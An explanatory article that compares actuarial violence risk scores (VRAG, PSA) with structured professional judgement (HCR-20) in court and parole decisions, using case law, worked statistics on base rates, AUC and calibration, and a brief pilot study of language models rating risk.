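# Actuarial scores and structured professional judgement in violence risk assessment: should a score bind a court or advise it?

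## Risk assessment in court: the basic ideas

Violence risk assessment means estimating how likely a person is to harm others, usually within a set period, so that a judge, parole board or protection service can decide what to do. Psychologists, psychiatrists and probation officers do most of these assessments. They may rely on experience alone, calculate a statistical score, or follow a guide that lists what they must consider but leaves the conclusion to them. Researchers have argued for decades over which method predicts violence best. Whether a court should follow a score or weigh it with everything else is a separate question.

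A federal case from Alabama shows why the question is hard. Joshua Potenza left voicemails threatening to kill a former college roommate, and a court found him not guilty by reason of insanity. To go free, he then had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that his release would not create a substantial risk of his injuring someone or seriously damaging someone else's property because of a mental disease or defect. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Joshua Richard Potenza* (2026), his record since the arrest was reassuring. He had spent 19 months in custody, moving among 20 jails and taking no medication for his bipolar disorder. The government's psychologist, Paige Voehringer, knew of no violence or threats by him in that time, even when other inmates attacked him.

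Voehringer had also scored him on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), a scale of psychopathic traits used to forecast reoffending. He scored 20, higher than 40% of prison inmates, which she reported as an average risk of recidivism. She used a structured guide called the HCR-20 to form her own opinion, which was that releasing him without conditions would create a substantial risk. Her reasons were that his threats had come with his mania, that bipolar symptoms wax and wane, and that he would leave custody with no supervision and probably no stable housing or treatment. The trial court accepted her view and committed him. In April 2026 the Eleventh Circuit affirmed, asking only whether the trial court's finding was plausible on the whole record.

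The file, the score and the opinion conflict less than they seem to, because they concerned somewhat different things. The clean record described his behaviour in jail. "Average" on the PCL-R meant average for prisoners, and Voehringer cited a study in which 80% of people scoring 19 or more had another violent event within six years, so each side could cite the same score in support. Potenza's lawyer pointed out that the HCR-20 counts a verbal threat as violence, while the statute covers bodily injury and serious property damage.

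### The decisions and the three methods

Many legal decisions depend on forecasts of violence. A bail judge decides whether to detain someone not yet convicted. A sentencing judge may weigh future danger when choosing between prison and supervision, and a parole board weighs it when deciding whether to release a prisoner early. Courts that order psychiatric detention must link the danger to a mental disorder. A court considering a protective order usually has to judge whether one particular person will attack another, often a partner or former partner, and the answer may matter within days.

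*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk scores in criminal courts, reports that studies mostly measure rearrest, new convictions and missed hearings. None of these is the same as violence. Many crimes go unreported, and the number of arrests depends partly on how heavily the police patrol an area. A tool that predicts missed hearings well may predict assaults poorly.

In unstructured judgement, the assessor forecasts violence from experience, with no fixed list of factors and no formula. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, adopt a definition in which the assessor picks, measures and combines the risk factors "solely according to his or her clinical experience and judgment". They give an extreme example from a Texas death penalty case, *Coble v. Texas*, in which a psychiatrist judged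 the defendant a high risk on this basis alone, having last met him 18 years earlier. The method lets an assessor use any fact, but it leaves a court with little way to check how much weight each fact received or whether the next defendant would be treated the same way.

An actuarial instrument combines a fixed set of items into a score by a fixed rule, and links the score to a risk level or an observed rate of reoffending. For example, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many US courts use before trial, combines nine factors into separate scores for missed hearings, new arrests and new violent arrests. Two people who enter the same facts get the same result. But because the items are fixed, the score does not reflect private information, meaning facts about the case that a human can see but that are not among the items.

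Structured professional judgement (SPJ) uses a fixed list of factors, as actuarial tools do, but no formula. The assessor rates each factor, drawn from research (the HCR-20 has twenty), and then judges whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high. This judgement is called the summary risk rating. In Potenza's case, the court's opinion lists twelve factors that Voehringer counted as raising his risk and seven that she counted as lowering it. The method has no rule for turning those counts into a level of risk, so she had to decide for herself that the risk was substantial. Researchers often add up the factor ratings to get a total score, which they can test as if the tool were actuarial.

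Actuarial tools and tools for structured professional judgement both spread quickly. Viljoen and colleagues report that researchers had developed more than 400 of them by 2010, and a 2009 survey found that 88% of American pretrial detention agencies had adopted one.

### From a binding score to no score

A court could treat a risk score in several ways. The strictest is to make it binding, so that the decision-maker must follow it. Louisiana has come closest to this. In 2018 its parole board began to consider a score called TIGER, which state officials and university researchers had developed to decide which classes and counselling each prisoner needed. Under a 2024 law, prisoners whom TIGER rates moderate or high risk can no longer have a parole hearing. TIGER forecasts reoffending of any kind, so a high score does not necessarily indicate a risk of violence. ProPublica, a US investigative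 news outlet, reported in 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, were rated moderate or high risk, although not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole.

One of them was Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old in a wheelchair, serving 20 years on drug charges. He had a clean disciplinary record and had taken anger management classes and drug treatment, but most of the items in the score come from a prisoner's past and none records what he has done in prison. Officials cancelled his hearing. In 2021, when the score was still only advisory, the board had unanimously paroled Alonzo Allen, who had the same score and a similar criminal history, after his warden spoke in his favour. Nearly four years later, Allen had not violated the terms of his parole. Many people with a moderate rating never reoffend, so his success does not prove the score wrong.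 But the two cases show how much the rule about the score can matter when the score is the same. Louisiana's rule also binds in only one direction, because a bad score rules out parole but a good one gets the prisoner only a hearing.

A softer rule makes the score the default. The judge follows it unless he or she gives reasons for an override, which is a person's departure from the risk level or recommendation that a score produces. A higher court can then read those reasons. American law on psychiatric detention already requires judges to explain their own findings, though no score sets the default. In *United States v. Christopher Perkins* (2023), the Fourth Circuit appeals court sent back a decision to recommit a man who had broken the conditions of his release, because the trial judge had not explained how those breaches made him dangerous. The court remarked that legal guidance had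 not kept up with thirty years of progress in the science of risk assessment. According to the case note *Revoking Conditional Discharge of Civil Commitment Requires a Clear Link*, it listed 38 factors linked to violence but declined to require judges to work through all of them.

With an advisory score, the decision-maker sees the result and may depart from it freely. The PCL-R score was advisory in Potenza's hearing, where it seems to have had little influence compared with the expert's opinion. An advisory score can have much more influence, as in the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Robert Boyd* (2026). Two psychologists disagreed about whether Boyd, who had a long history of sexual offences against children, could stay in the community. One had used actuarial instruments, and the other had relied on his expertise, the research literature and his evaluation of Boyd. The trial judge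 believed the first, and the appeals court noted that the judge had found the use of actuarial instruments "particularly significant". The forecast concerned sexual offending. The judge also had plenty of other evidence against Boyd, so it is hard to say how much the score affected the result.

Another possibility is to show the judge the score only after the judge has formed a view. This is meant to keep the judge's reading of the case independent, since a number seen early may act as an anchor. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite several experiments in which professional judges were susceptible to anchoring. The judge can still revise the initial view after seeing the score, and recording both views would show what changed.

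The last option is to use no score. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a US reform group that had once supported pretrial tools, took this position in 2020 because it was concerned that the tools deepen racial inequity. Without a score, a judge who must decide whether someone is dangerous will still make a forecast, using unstructured judgement.

Much of the choice among these rules depends on what judges do with the facts that a score leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish two things that a human adds to the recorded data: relevant facts that the tool does not use, and noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. A binding score excludes both, so an advisory score improves on it only if the relevant facts do more good than the noise does harm. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may be different for bail than for parole or psychiatric detention.

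### How good is a forecast?

Suppose that 1,000 people come before a court and that 100 of them will be violent within a year if released. The base rate, meaning the share who will be violent, is then 10%. Suppose also that a tool flags 70% of the people who will be violent and clears 70% of those who will not.

| | Will be violent | Will not be violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 70 | 270 | 340 |
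| Tool clears | 30 | 630 | 660 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 270 people the tool flags who would not have been violent are false positives, and the 30 it clears who go on to be violent are false negatives. Of the 340 people it flags, only 70, or about 21%, will be violent, while about 95% of those it clears will not be. An expert could truthfully tell the court that a flagged person is more than four times as likely to be violent as a cleared one, and the defence could truthfully reply that nearly four in five flagged people will not be violent.

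The figure of 21% is low mostly because of the base rate. Peaceful people outnumber violent ones nine to one, so even a modest error rate among the peaceful produces many false positives. If the base rate were 30%, the same tool would be right about half the people it flagged. At 1%, it would be right about roughly one in 43. Overall accuracy is also a poor way to judge the tool, because it is right about 700 of the 1,000 people, while a rule that cleared everybody would be right about 900 and prevent no violence.

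Researchers therefore usually report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, if each of the 100 people who were violent is paired with each of the 900 who were not, the tool flags the violent person and clears the other in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7). In 42% it gives both people the same result, and by convention each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.49 + 0.21, or 0.70. Real tools perform at about this level. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 68 studies from thirteen countries in which the average AUC was 0.72 for violent offending, 0.66 for criminal offending generally and 0.74 for sexual offending.

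An AUC measures how well a tool ranks people, and it stays at 0.70 in the example whether the base rate is 30% or 1%. It does not measure how likely a particular defendant is to be violent. That requires calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and the rates later observed. Suppose the tool's makers print "21%" beside the flag and a court then uses it on a population where only 5% will be violent. The tool ranks people as well as before, but the true figure for flagged people is now about 11%, so the printed number is nearly double what it should be. Conversely, a tool that gave everyone in the original group a 10% risk would be perfectly calibrated overall but useless for telling people apart. Few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. This omission matters for any rule that ties a legal consequence to a stated probability.

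Somebody must also choose the cut-off score above which people are flagged. Lowering it flags more of the 100 who would be violent, but also more of the 900 who would not. Statistics can describe this trade-off, but how many peaceful people a court may detain to prevent one assault is a value judgement. If the score is binding, whoever sets the cut-off makes that judgement for everybody. With an advisory score, each judge makes it case by case, perhaps without saying so, and a lenient judge and a strict one may decide differently even when they agree about the risk.

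### What the records leave out

The table above shows the outcome for all 1,000 people, which no court ever has. Courts can see reoffending in the community only among the people they release. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can badly distort a study.

Suppose that judges release everyone the tool clears and detain half of the 340 people it flags. They choose well, using private information such as a recent threat, so the 170 they detain include 50 of the 70 who would have been violent. Among the 170 flagged people they release, a researcher would find that 20, or about 12%, were violent. This makes the flag look much weaker than it is, and the AUC among released people drops from 0.70 to about 0.60. If the researcher then assumes that the detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, they will estimate that 12% of the detained people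 would have been violent, when the true figure is 29%. A study that relied on this assumption would understate the risk of replacing the judges with the score. If the judges had instead detained flagged people more or less at random, the assumption would have done little harm. Researchers cannot tell from the records alone which way the judges made their decisions.

When courts assign cases to judges at random, lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have detained, and the outcomes of those released fill part of the gap in the data. The gap remains for people whom even the most lenient judge detains.

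Measures short of detention can also distort a tool's measured accuracy. A court that believes a man is dangerous may order treatment, supervision or a ban on approaching his former partner. If the measure prevents him from being violent, he is counted as a false positive, even though the forecast was right about what would have happened without it. If all 340 people flagged in the original example are released and supervision halves the number who are violent, 35 are violent instead of 70. The observed rate of violence among them falls to about 10% and the AUC to about 0.61, so the tool looks less accurate because supervision prevented violence. If a measure instead makes violence more likely, for example because someone loses a job or a home, it can make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

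Follow-up studies can reduce this problem by recording what was done about each forecast, though the people who receive the most supervision are usually those who worried the assessor most. A better test randomly assigns the measure among people with the same score and compares the outcomes. No such comparison is available in Potenza's case. Voehringer forecast what would happen if Potenza were released without conditions, and recommended commitment partly so that Potenza's doctors could prepare a supervised release. If Potenza is eventually released under such a plan and harms nobody, that outcome will not show whether the forecast was correct and the plan worked, or whether he would have harmed nobody anyway.

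## How scores and structured judgements are made

An actuarial instrument starts with a group of people whose later behaviour is already on record. Its makers search the old files for facts that separate those who became violent from those who did not. They assign points to these facts and publish the rate of violence at each level of the total score. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) was one of the first such instruments and is still among the most widely used.

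### Building the VRAG

The VRAG's developers studied 618 violent offenders with mental disorders from a secure psychiatric hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. *Current Risk Assessment Instruments* (Cooke) reports that the hospital had detained these patients between 1965 and 1980, and that police files supplied the record of their later violence, which ranged from assault to murder. *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* (Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues, 2014) reports that the follow-up averaged 6.8 years after discharge and counted charges as well as convictions. By that measure, 31% of the men were violent again.

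This base rate was the standard for choosing and weighting the items. A characteristic received positive points if men who had it reoffended more often than the group as a whole, and negative points if they reoffended less often. The bigger the difference, the more points it added or subtracted. The final list had twelve items.

The invented case of a prisoner, Colin Marsh, illustrates how the scoring works. At 41, he beat up a neighbour whom he suspected of having an affair with his wife, and the neighbour needed hospital treatment. Three years later, a parole board must decide whether to release him. The points below come from the State of Tennessee's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG)*, a scoring form for assessors.

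| Item | Possible points | Marsh | His points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lived with both parents to age 16 | −2 or +3 | Yes | −2 |
| Trouble at elementary school | −1 to +5 | None | −1 |
| Signs of alcohol problems, out of five | −1 to +2 | Two: heavy drinking as an adult, and drunk during the offence | 0 |
| Marital status | −2 or +1 | Has been married | −2 |
| Earlier non-violent offences | −2 to +3 | None | −2 |
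| Failed on an earlier conditional release | 0 or +3 | No | 0 |
| Age at the offence | −5 to +2 | 41 | −5 |
| Victim's injury | −2 to +2 | Hospital treatment | 0 |
| Any female victim | −1 or +1 | No | +1 |
| Personality disorder | −2 or +3 | No | −2 |
| Schizophrenia | −3 or +1 | No | +1 |
| Psychopathy Checklist score | −3 to +12 | 8 | −3 |
| **Total** | | | **−15** |

Some of the weights look perverse because they reflect how often men in the sample were violent again, not how serious their crimes were. An offender who killed his victim loses two points, while one who caused little or no injury gains two, and a diagnosis of schizophrenia lowers the score. Men who had killed and men with schizophrenia were violent again less often than the rest of the sample, which was made up of violent offenders in one hospital, not members of the general public.

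The scoring also takes some judgement. A rater must decide whether trouble at school was moderate, which adds two points, or severe, which adds five. Under Tennessee's guidelines, for example, two suspensions for truancy are moderate and punching a teacher is severe. Wirove, Olver and Haag (2022), in *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised*, had two people independently score 30 files on the tool's later revision. The total scores agreed closely, but the raters put only 17 of the 30 people at the same risk level, out of nine levels. They differed by one level on 12 people and by two levels on one.

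Finally, to attach a rate to each score, the makers divided the totals into nine ranges, or bins, and counted how many men in each bin were violent again within seven years. The last column below shows what Rossegger and colleagues found when they scored 206 men in Zurich before discharge and followed them for the same period.

| VRAG score | Share of Ontario sample | Violent again, Ontario | Violent again, Zurich |
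|---|---|---|---|
| −22 or less | 1.8% | 0% | Nobody in this bin |
| −21 to −15 | 11.5% | 8% | 10% |
| −14 to −8 | 16.3% | 12% | 0% |
| −7 to −1 | 18.0% | 17% | 10% |
| 0 to 6 | 18.8% | 35% | 15% |
| 7 to 13 | 15.5% | 44% | 19% |
| 14 to 20 | 12.0% | 55% | 32% |
| 21 to 27 | 4.7% | 76% | 50% |
| 28 or more | 1.5% | 100% | 43% |

Marsh's score of −15 puts him in the second-lowest bin, where 8% of the Ontario men were violent again. The rates in the highest and lowest bins are based on very few people. The top bin has a rate of 100%, but it held only 1.5% of the sample, or about nine men. The weights and the rates also came from the same men, so the table probably fits them better than it would fit anyone else.

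In Zurich, men with higher scores still tended to reoffend more, but most of the rates were far below the printed Ontario figures. Nearly two-thirds of these men had court-ordered therapy, which may have prevented some violence. Even so, a Zurich court that quoted the Ontario figures would usually have overstated how many men went on to be violent.

An agency that uses the VRAG must also decide how to label the scores. Tennessee labels scores of −8 and below low, −7 to 13 medium, and 14 and above high. "Medium" therefore covers three bins, with Ontario rates from 17% to 44%. The state tells assessors not to assign women a category, because research had not supported the VRAG's predictions for women.

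A revised version, the VRAG-R, appeared in 2013. Its makers used a larger sample that included most of the original men, according to *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026). *Improving Risk Communication* (Helmus and Quinsey, 2022) analysed a slightly smaller version of that sample, with 1,238 people. Follow-up now lasted up to 49 years, according to Palo Alto University's *Keep out of trouble*, so it could include men who were still locked up during the earlier studies.

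The revised version, the VRAG-R, dropped the items that gave lower scores for homicide and schizophrenia, and added one on sexual offending. It also replaced the full Psychopathy Checklist with the part on antisocial behaviour, which takes less time to score. Totals run from −34 to +46. The nine new bins hold roughly equal numbers of people, so the rate for the highest bin no longer depends on a handful of men. Within five years, 8% of people in the lowest bin and 80% in the highest were violent again. The VRAG-R ranks people about as well as the original did, but its printed rates can be far too high elsewhere. Wirove and colleagues calculated that the rates overpredicted violent reoffending by a factor of 4.6 among people in Alberta whom courts had found not criminally responsible.

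All twelve items in the revised version are static, meaning they describe a person's history and treatment does not lower them. The original is much the same, so almost nothing Marsh does in prison can raise or lower his score.

### The PSA and the table that follows it

The PSA works in a similar way but needs only the defendant's age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal history. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) specifies that the answers come from the adult record. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an organisation that supports courts using the tool, publishes the list in APPR's *How the PSA Works*:

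- age at arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time of arrest
- any earlier misdemeanour conviction
- any earlier felony conviction
- any earlier conviction for violence
- missed hearings in the past two years
- missed hearings before that
- any earlier sentence of incarceration

Each score uses a different set of the nine facts. The score for missed hearings uses a pending charge, any earlier conviction and both kinds of missed hearing. The score for new arrests uses seven of the nine. The violence score uses whether the current offence is violent, whether a person accused of a violent offence is 20 or younger, any pending charge, any earlier conviction and any earlier conviction for violence. The first two scores run from 1 to 6, while the third becomes a flag that is either present or absent. Only this flag concerns violence, and it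 forecasts an arrest for violence rather than violence itself.

APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits staff from calculating scores by hand, to avoid human error. The worry is reasonable, since Papalia, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women*, rechecked the totals an Australian prison service had recorded for another tool and found that some were added up incorrectly.

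A score of 4 for new arrests is only a forecast. Each jurisdiction writes its own table to turn the scores into recommendations, such as release without conditions, supervision or cash bail. APPR calls this table a Release Conditions Matrix. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) calls this step the Decision Making Framework and points out that the scores are the same everywhere, but the framework adds local circumstances and values.

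Suppose two counties each arrest a man who scores 4 for missed hearings and 4 for new arrests, with no violence flag. One county's table recommends release with text-message reminders, while the other's recommends weekly visits to a supervising officer. Both counties may believe the same forecast, and neither has made a statistical mistake. The second is less willing to risk a missed hearing or an arrest, or perhaps it has more officers.

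APPR forbids courts to combine the three scores into one number, but each defendant gets a single recommendation. The people who write the table must therefore decide how much weight to give a likely missed hearing compared with a likely arrest, and how much more weight to give the violence flag than either. They also choose the level of risk at which the recommendation is no longer release. Like the choice of a cut-off score, these are value judgements that data about past defendants cannot settle.

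A judge who had to follow the PSA's recommendation would therefore be bound by a local policy as well as a forecast, and could reasonably accept the forecast but reject the policy. This distinction is easy to miss because people often use "PSA" to mean both the forecast and the policy, as Imai and colleagues do for brevity.

Imai and colleagues also argue that a risk score does not by itself justify a recommendation. A score estimates what will happen if the court does not intervene, but the court needs to know what an intervention would change. With cash bail, for example, some defendants would avoid a new arrest of any kind whether or not bail was set, and some would be arrested either way. For others, bail would prevent an arrest, and for a few it might lead to one. A high score does not distinguish defendants whose arrest bail would prevent from those it would not affect. Nobody can observe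 the same person both with and without bail, so telling these defendants apart requires stronger assumptions than forecasting arrests does.

### The HCR-20, step by step

The HCR-20 is named after its three groups of factors: historical, clinical and risk management. Kevin Douglas, Stephen Hart, Christopher Webster and Henrik Belfrage published the current version, Version 3, in 2013. According to Simon Fraser University's *HCR-20 (Version 3)*, researchers have evaluated Version 2 more than 200 times, and 35 countries have adopted or evaluated it.

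*The utility of the Historical Clinical Risk -20 Scale* lists all the factors in the earlier version. The ten historical factors include previous violence, unstable relationships, employment problems, substance use, major mental illness and failure under earlier supervision. The five clinical factors describe the person's recent state, such as lack of insight, impulsivity and active symptoms. The five risk management factors concern life after the assessment and include unrealistic plans, lack of personal support and stress. Version 3 keeps this structure but amends some of the factors. Major mental illness is a risk factor in the HCR-20, whereas a diagnosis of schizophrenia lowers the VRAG score.

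The assessor first reads the files and, where possible, interviews the person. They then rate each factor as absent, possibly or partly present, or present. If there is no reliable information about a factor, the assessor can leave it out.

The assessor next judges whether each factor is relevant to the person's violence, a step that Version 3 added. A factor can be present but have nothing to do with that violence. Two men may both have trouble keeping a job, but only one of them drinks and starts fights when he is out of work. Unemployment is relevant to his risk, and finding him a job might reduce it, but unemployment may not be relevant to the other man's risk.

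The assessor then writes a formulation, which is an explanation of why this person has been violent and what might make them violent again. The Version 3 manual, as quoted in Chevalier (2017), *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores*, describes this as deriving "an individual theory of risk". The assessor uses the formulation to develop scenarios describing what this person might do, to whom, how soon and how badly. The assessor also writes a management plan for preventing each scenario, for example through treatment, supervision or protection for a likely victim.

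The last step is a summary risk rating of low, moderate or high. Papalia and colleagues describe it as a rating of both risk and case priority. A "high" rating means that the case needs urgent attention, but it does not correspond to a fixed probability of violence.

### Where the two methods part

Suppose that Marsh's wife has divorced him since the attack and he seems to have accepted it. He has finished an alcohol programme and plans to live with his brother after his release. Shortly before the hearing, prison staff open a letter to his brother. In the letter, Marsh writes that he is going to kill his former wife's new partner, gives the man's address and asks his brother to have a hunting rifle ready.

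None of the twelve VRAG items covers threats, plans or access to weapons. The divorce doesn't change the score either, because the form records only whether a person has ever been married. Marsh's score is therefore still −15, and the rate listed for that score is still 8%.

Before the letter arrived, an assessor using the HCR-20 would have found three historical factors present: violence, relationship problems and alcohol. Assuming the other seventeen factors were absent, the letter changes three of them. It shows violent intent, makes Marsh's plan to live with his brother dangerous, and shows that he is coping with the divorce much worse than he had seemed.

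The assessor's formulation might be that Marsh becomes violent when he believes another man has taken his wife, and that drink makes this more likely. One scenario is that he shoots the new partner within days of release. Another is that he turns up drunk at his former wife's home and attacks whoever opens the door. The plan might include removing the rifle, finding him somewhere else to live, banning contact, testing him for alcohol and warning the couple. The assessor rates his risk of violence as high.

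| | Without the letter | With the letter |
|---|---|---|
| VRAG score | −15 | −15 |
| Rate for that score in the Ontario sample | 8% | 8% |
| HCR-20 total score, out of 40 | 6 | 12 |
| HCR-20 summary risk rating | Low | High |

The two methods give different results only because of the letter. Without it, both would rate Marsh as low risk. A court that had to follow the VRAG would still treat him as low risk despite the letter.

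The total score in the third row counts one point for each factor partly present and two for each factor present. The manual discourages clinicians from calculating it. Even with the letter, Marsh's total is 12 out of 40, because fourteen of the twenty factors are absent. A cut-off of, say, 20 would have missed the danger, as the VRAG did, even though the assessor had recorded every relevant fact.

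The HCR-20 rejects cut-offs for this kind of reason. A total gives a death threat the same weight as a poor work record, and it doesn't reflect whether a factor is related to this person's violence or how the facts fit together. In Marsh's case, the jealousy, the address and the rifle are much more alarming together than separately. Supporters of structured judgement add that a probability of "violence" covers everything from a punch to a murder and doesn't indicate who is in danger or how soon. Chevalier quotes a similar argument from the SAVRY, a structured guide for adolescents, which stresses that risk changes over time and often depends on a person's circumstances.

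Some services use cut-offs anyway. At Corrections Victoria, the prison service that Papalia and colleagues studied, clinicians use files to score the historical factors of women in the violent-offender stream. Only women who score at least 8 points out of 20 go on to a full HCR-20 assessment. This saves expert time, but if a service applied the same rule to Marsh, who scored 6, the assessment would end before anyone considered the letter.

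The assessor could still be wrong. Marsh may have been boasting, and the HCR-20 has no table showing how often men who write such letters go on to kill someone. Another assessor might rate him moderate. Discretion to raise a rating because of a death threat also allows an assessor to raise it because a prisoner was rude in the interview.

The VRAG's 8% could be correct too. It is the share of a group who were violent in any way over seven years, and a group with a low rate can still include a man who is planning a murder. The parole board has to decide whether this letter is good enough evidence that Marsh is planning one.

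### Arithmetic, machine learning and language models

The PSA adds up points for nine facts, and the LS/RNR, which Victorian prisons use to forecast reoffending of any kind, adds up 43 items worth one point each, so a person could calculate either score by hand. Researchers sometimes call these scores AI. Imai and colleagues, for instance, compare decisions by "human-alone", "human-with-AI" and "AI-alone" systems, where the AI is the PSA with its local table.

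Machine-learning models learn from past cases how to combine the inputs, including in ways nobody specified, so it can be hard to explain why a defendant got a particular result. Such models appear to be rare in courts, where risk scores are usually calculated by simple addition.

Language models such as ChatGPT can read a case history and give a rating with reasons, so they could attempt the part of the HCR-20 that is left to professional judgement. Farber (2025) tried this in a small pilot study, *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*. Three clinical criminologists, each with a current HCR-20 qualification and at least eight years' experience, rated ten invented cases, as did the versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini available in September 2024.

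The models agreed with one another more than the criminologists did, scoring 0.79 against 0.56 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The models also rated the risk higher, at an average of 3.4 on a five-point scale against 2.8, and gave more weight to the past. In one case, a criminologist noted that a patient with a violent history had controlled his impulses much better over the previous six months, while Claude treated the history as a sign that he was likely to be violent again.

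This agreement does not show that the models were accurate. They may have learned the same habits from similar text, including giving too much weight to old offences. Or the models may have been right, and the criminologists may have given too much weight to recent good behaviour. The study cannot settle this because the people in the cases were invented, so there were no real outcomes to compare with the judgements.

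Other features of the pilot limit what it can show about the HCR-20. Farber did not give the models the manual, so they followed general instructions about professional judgement, and the five-point scale does not come from the HCR-20. Some of the published percentages also cannot be right. For example, the article reports that 7.7% of the models' 30 ratings were in the lowest category, which would be 2.3 ratings. The models are more than two years old, and current ones might rate the cases differently.

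Farber suggests that a model could write a first report for a clinician to revise, and counts it as an advantage that the model's consistency could anchor human judgement. But if the models do overrate risk, clinicians who start from their ratings may overrate it too. To find out whether the models overrate risk, researchers would need to give them real files on people whose later behaviour is known, like those the VRAG's makers had for their 618 men.

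## The theoretical case for following a formula

The parole board in Marsh's case cannot follow both the score, which puts him in a group with an 8% rate of violence, and the assessor, who rates his risk as high. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, make this point against professionals who say the two methods complement each other. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school, and the admissions committee predicts the opposite from the same facts, the school still has to admit or reject the applicant. When the two methods disagree, most of the theoretical arguments favour the formula, though they rest on assumptions that do not hold in every case.

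### Collecting facts and combining them

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist and psychotherapist, set out the main argument in a 1954 book. He separated two steps that people tend to treat as one. The first is collecting facts from interviews, tests or files. The second is combining those facts into a forecast, either by thinking them over or by applying a fixed rule. The dispute concerns only the second step, since both methods can use the same evidence. A psychologist can interpret test scores by intuition, and a formula can include an interviewer's impressions.

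Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study in which Wittman combined 30 items by a fixed rule to predict which patients with schizophrenia would improve after electroshock therapy. Many of the items were loose clinical impressions, such as whether a patient's character was more "anal" than "oral". Wittman chose the weights by judgement after reading earlier research. The published figures imply that the scale was correct for about 81% of the 343 patients, compared with 45% for the hospital's psychiatrists. Psychiatrists formed impressions like these every day, so the scale's advantage probably came from the way it combined them.

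In a 1966 review, the psychologist Jack Sawyer sorted studies by how researchers had collected the data and how they had combined them. Formulas did better than people with either clinicians' observations or mechanically collected data such as test scores, and best when they had both. Sawyer concluded that clinicians were more useful for supplying ratings to a formula than for making the final forecast. Letting clinicians revise the formula's result, an arrangement courts now call an advisory score, did not make them more accurate than the formula alone.

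Following Sawyer's advice with the HCR-20 would mean having the assessor rate the twenty factors and using a formula to turn the ratings into a level of risk. The total score that researchers use is a crude version of such a formula.

In a later essay, Meehl wrote that clinicians have powers nobody could easily duplicate, because a clinician is "himself an organism like his client". But he thought straightforward prediction was a poor use of them.

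### Why a fixed rule should combine better

A formula gives the same result whenever the facts are the same, but a person often does not. This inconsistency makes a person's forecasts less accurate. Suppose that a psychologist's way of weighing the facts, if applied consistently, would produce forecasts that correlate 0.40 with later violence (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Because of tiredness, mood and the order of the cases, the psychologist's actual forecasts correlate only 0.80 with those consistent forecasts. If the errors are unrelated to who becomes violent, the actual forecasts will correlate 0.40 × 0.80, or 0.32, with violence.

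Lewis Goldberg, another American psychologist, tested this idea in 1970. For each of a group of clinicians who had used a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, he worked out the formula that best reproduced the clinician's judgements. The formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They were more accurate because they left out the clinicians' inconsistency, not because they contained better knowledge of mental illness, since Goldberg had not fitted them to the correct diagnoses.

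Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a similar result from bail courts. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict judges' own release decisions and found that following the model would have reduced crime more than the judges did. In that study, "crime" mostly meant missed hearings, not violence.

Replacing a judge with a model of his or her usual practice improves accuracy only if the judge's departures from that practice are random errors. Sometimes a judge departs from it for a good reason, such as a threatening letter, and the model would not take that into account. Goldberg's clinicians saw only the test scores, so they had no such information to act on.

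A formula can also weight each fact by how well it has predicted in the past, whereas people often give too much weight to whatever is most striking. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges that Kleinberg and colleagues studied relied too heavily on the current charge. They tended to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. In an experiment on bail decisions, a rule with only two factors best explained about three-quarters of the participants' choices, although judges say they weigh many.

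The VRAG's scoring of homicide is an extreme example of setting weights from recorded outcomes. It counts a killing in the offender's favour, which an assessor who had just seen photographs of the dead victim would find hard to do. But a weight is only as reliable as the records behind it, and the VRAG's developers later dropped this one.

The weights in a formula may matter less than they seem to. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that a formula with equal weights will predict nearly as well as one with the best weights, provided that someone has chosen relevant items and knows whether each one points to a higher or lower outcome. Risk factors tend to occur together, so changing their weights has little effect on how people rank. Weights calculated from one sample also partly reflect chance, so they predict somewhat less accurately in other samples. Grove and Meehl add that if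 the best weights for two populations differ a lot, equal weights will usually predict better in either one than weights taken from the other.

One of the oldest actuarial studies used equal weights. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 3,000 people paroled in Illinois and counted how many of 21 factors were in each person's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, which is a broader outcome than violence. But when Grove pooled studies from many fields, weighted formulas did best and simple sums like Burgess's did less well.

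Dawes's argument helps to explain why a score can still rank people well far from where it was developed, as the VRAG did in Zurich. It does not justify relying on the score's published probabilities in a new setting.

### The broken-leg case

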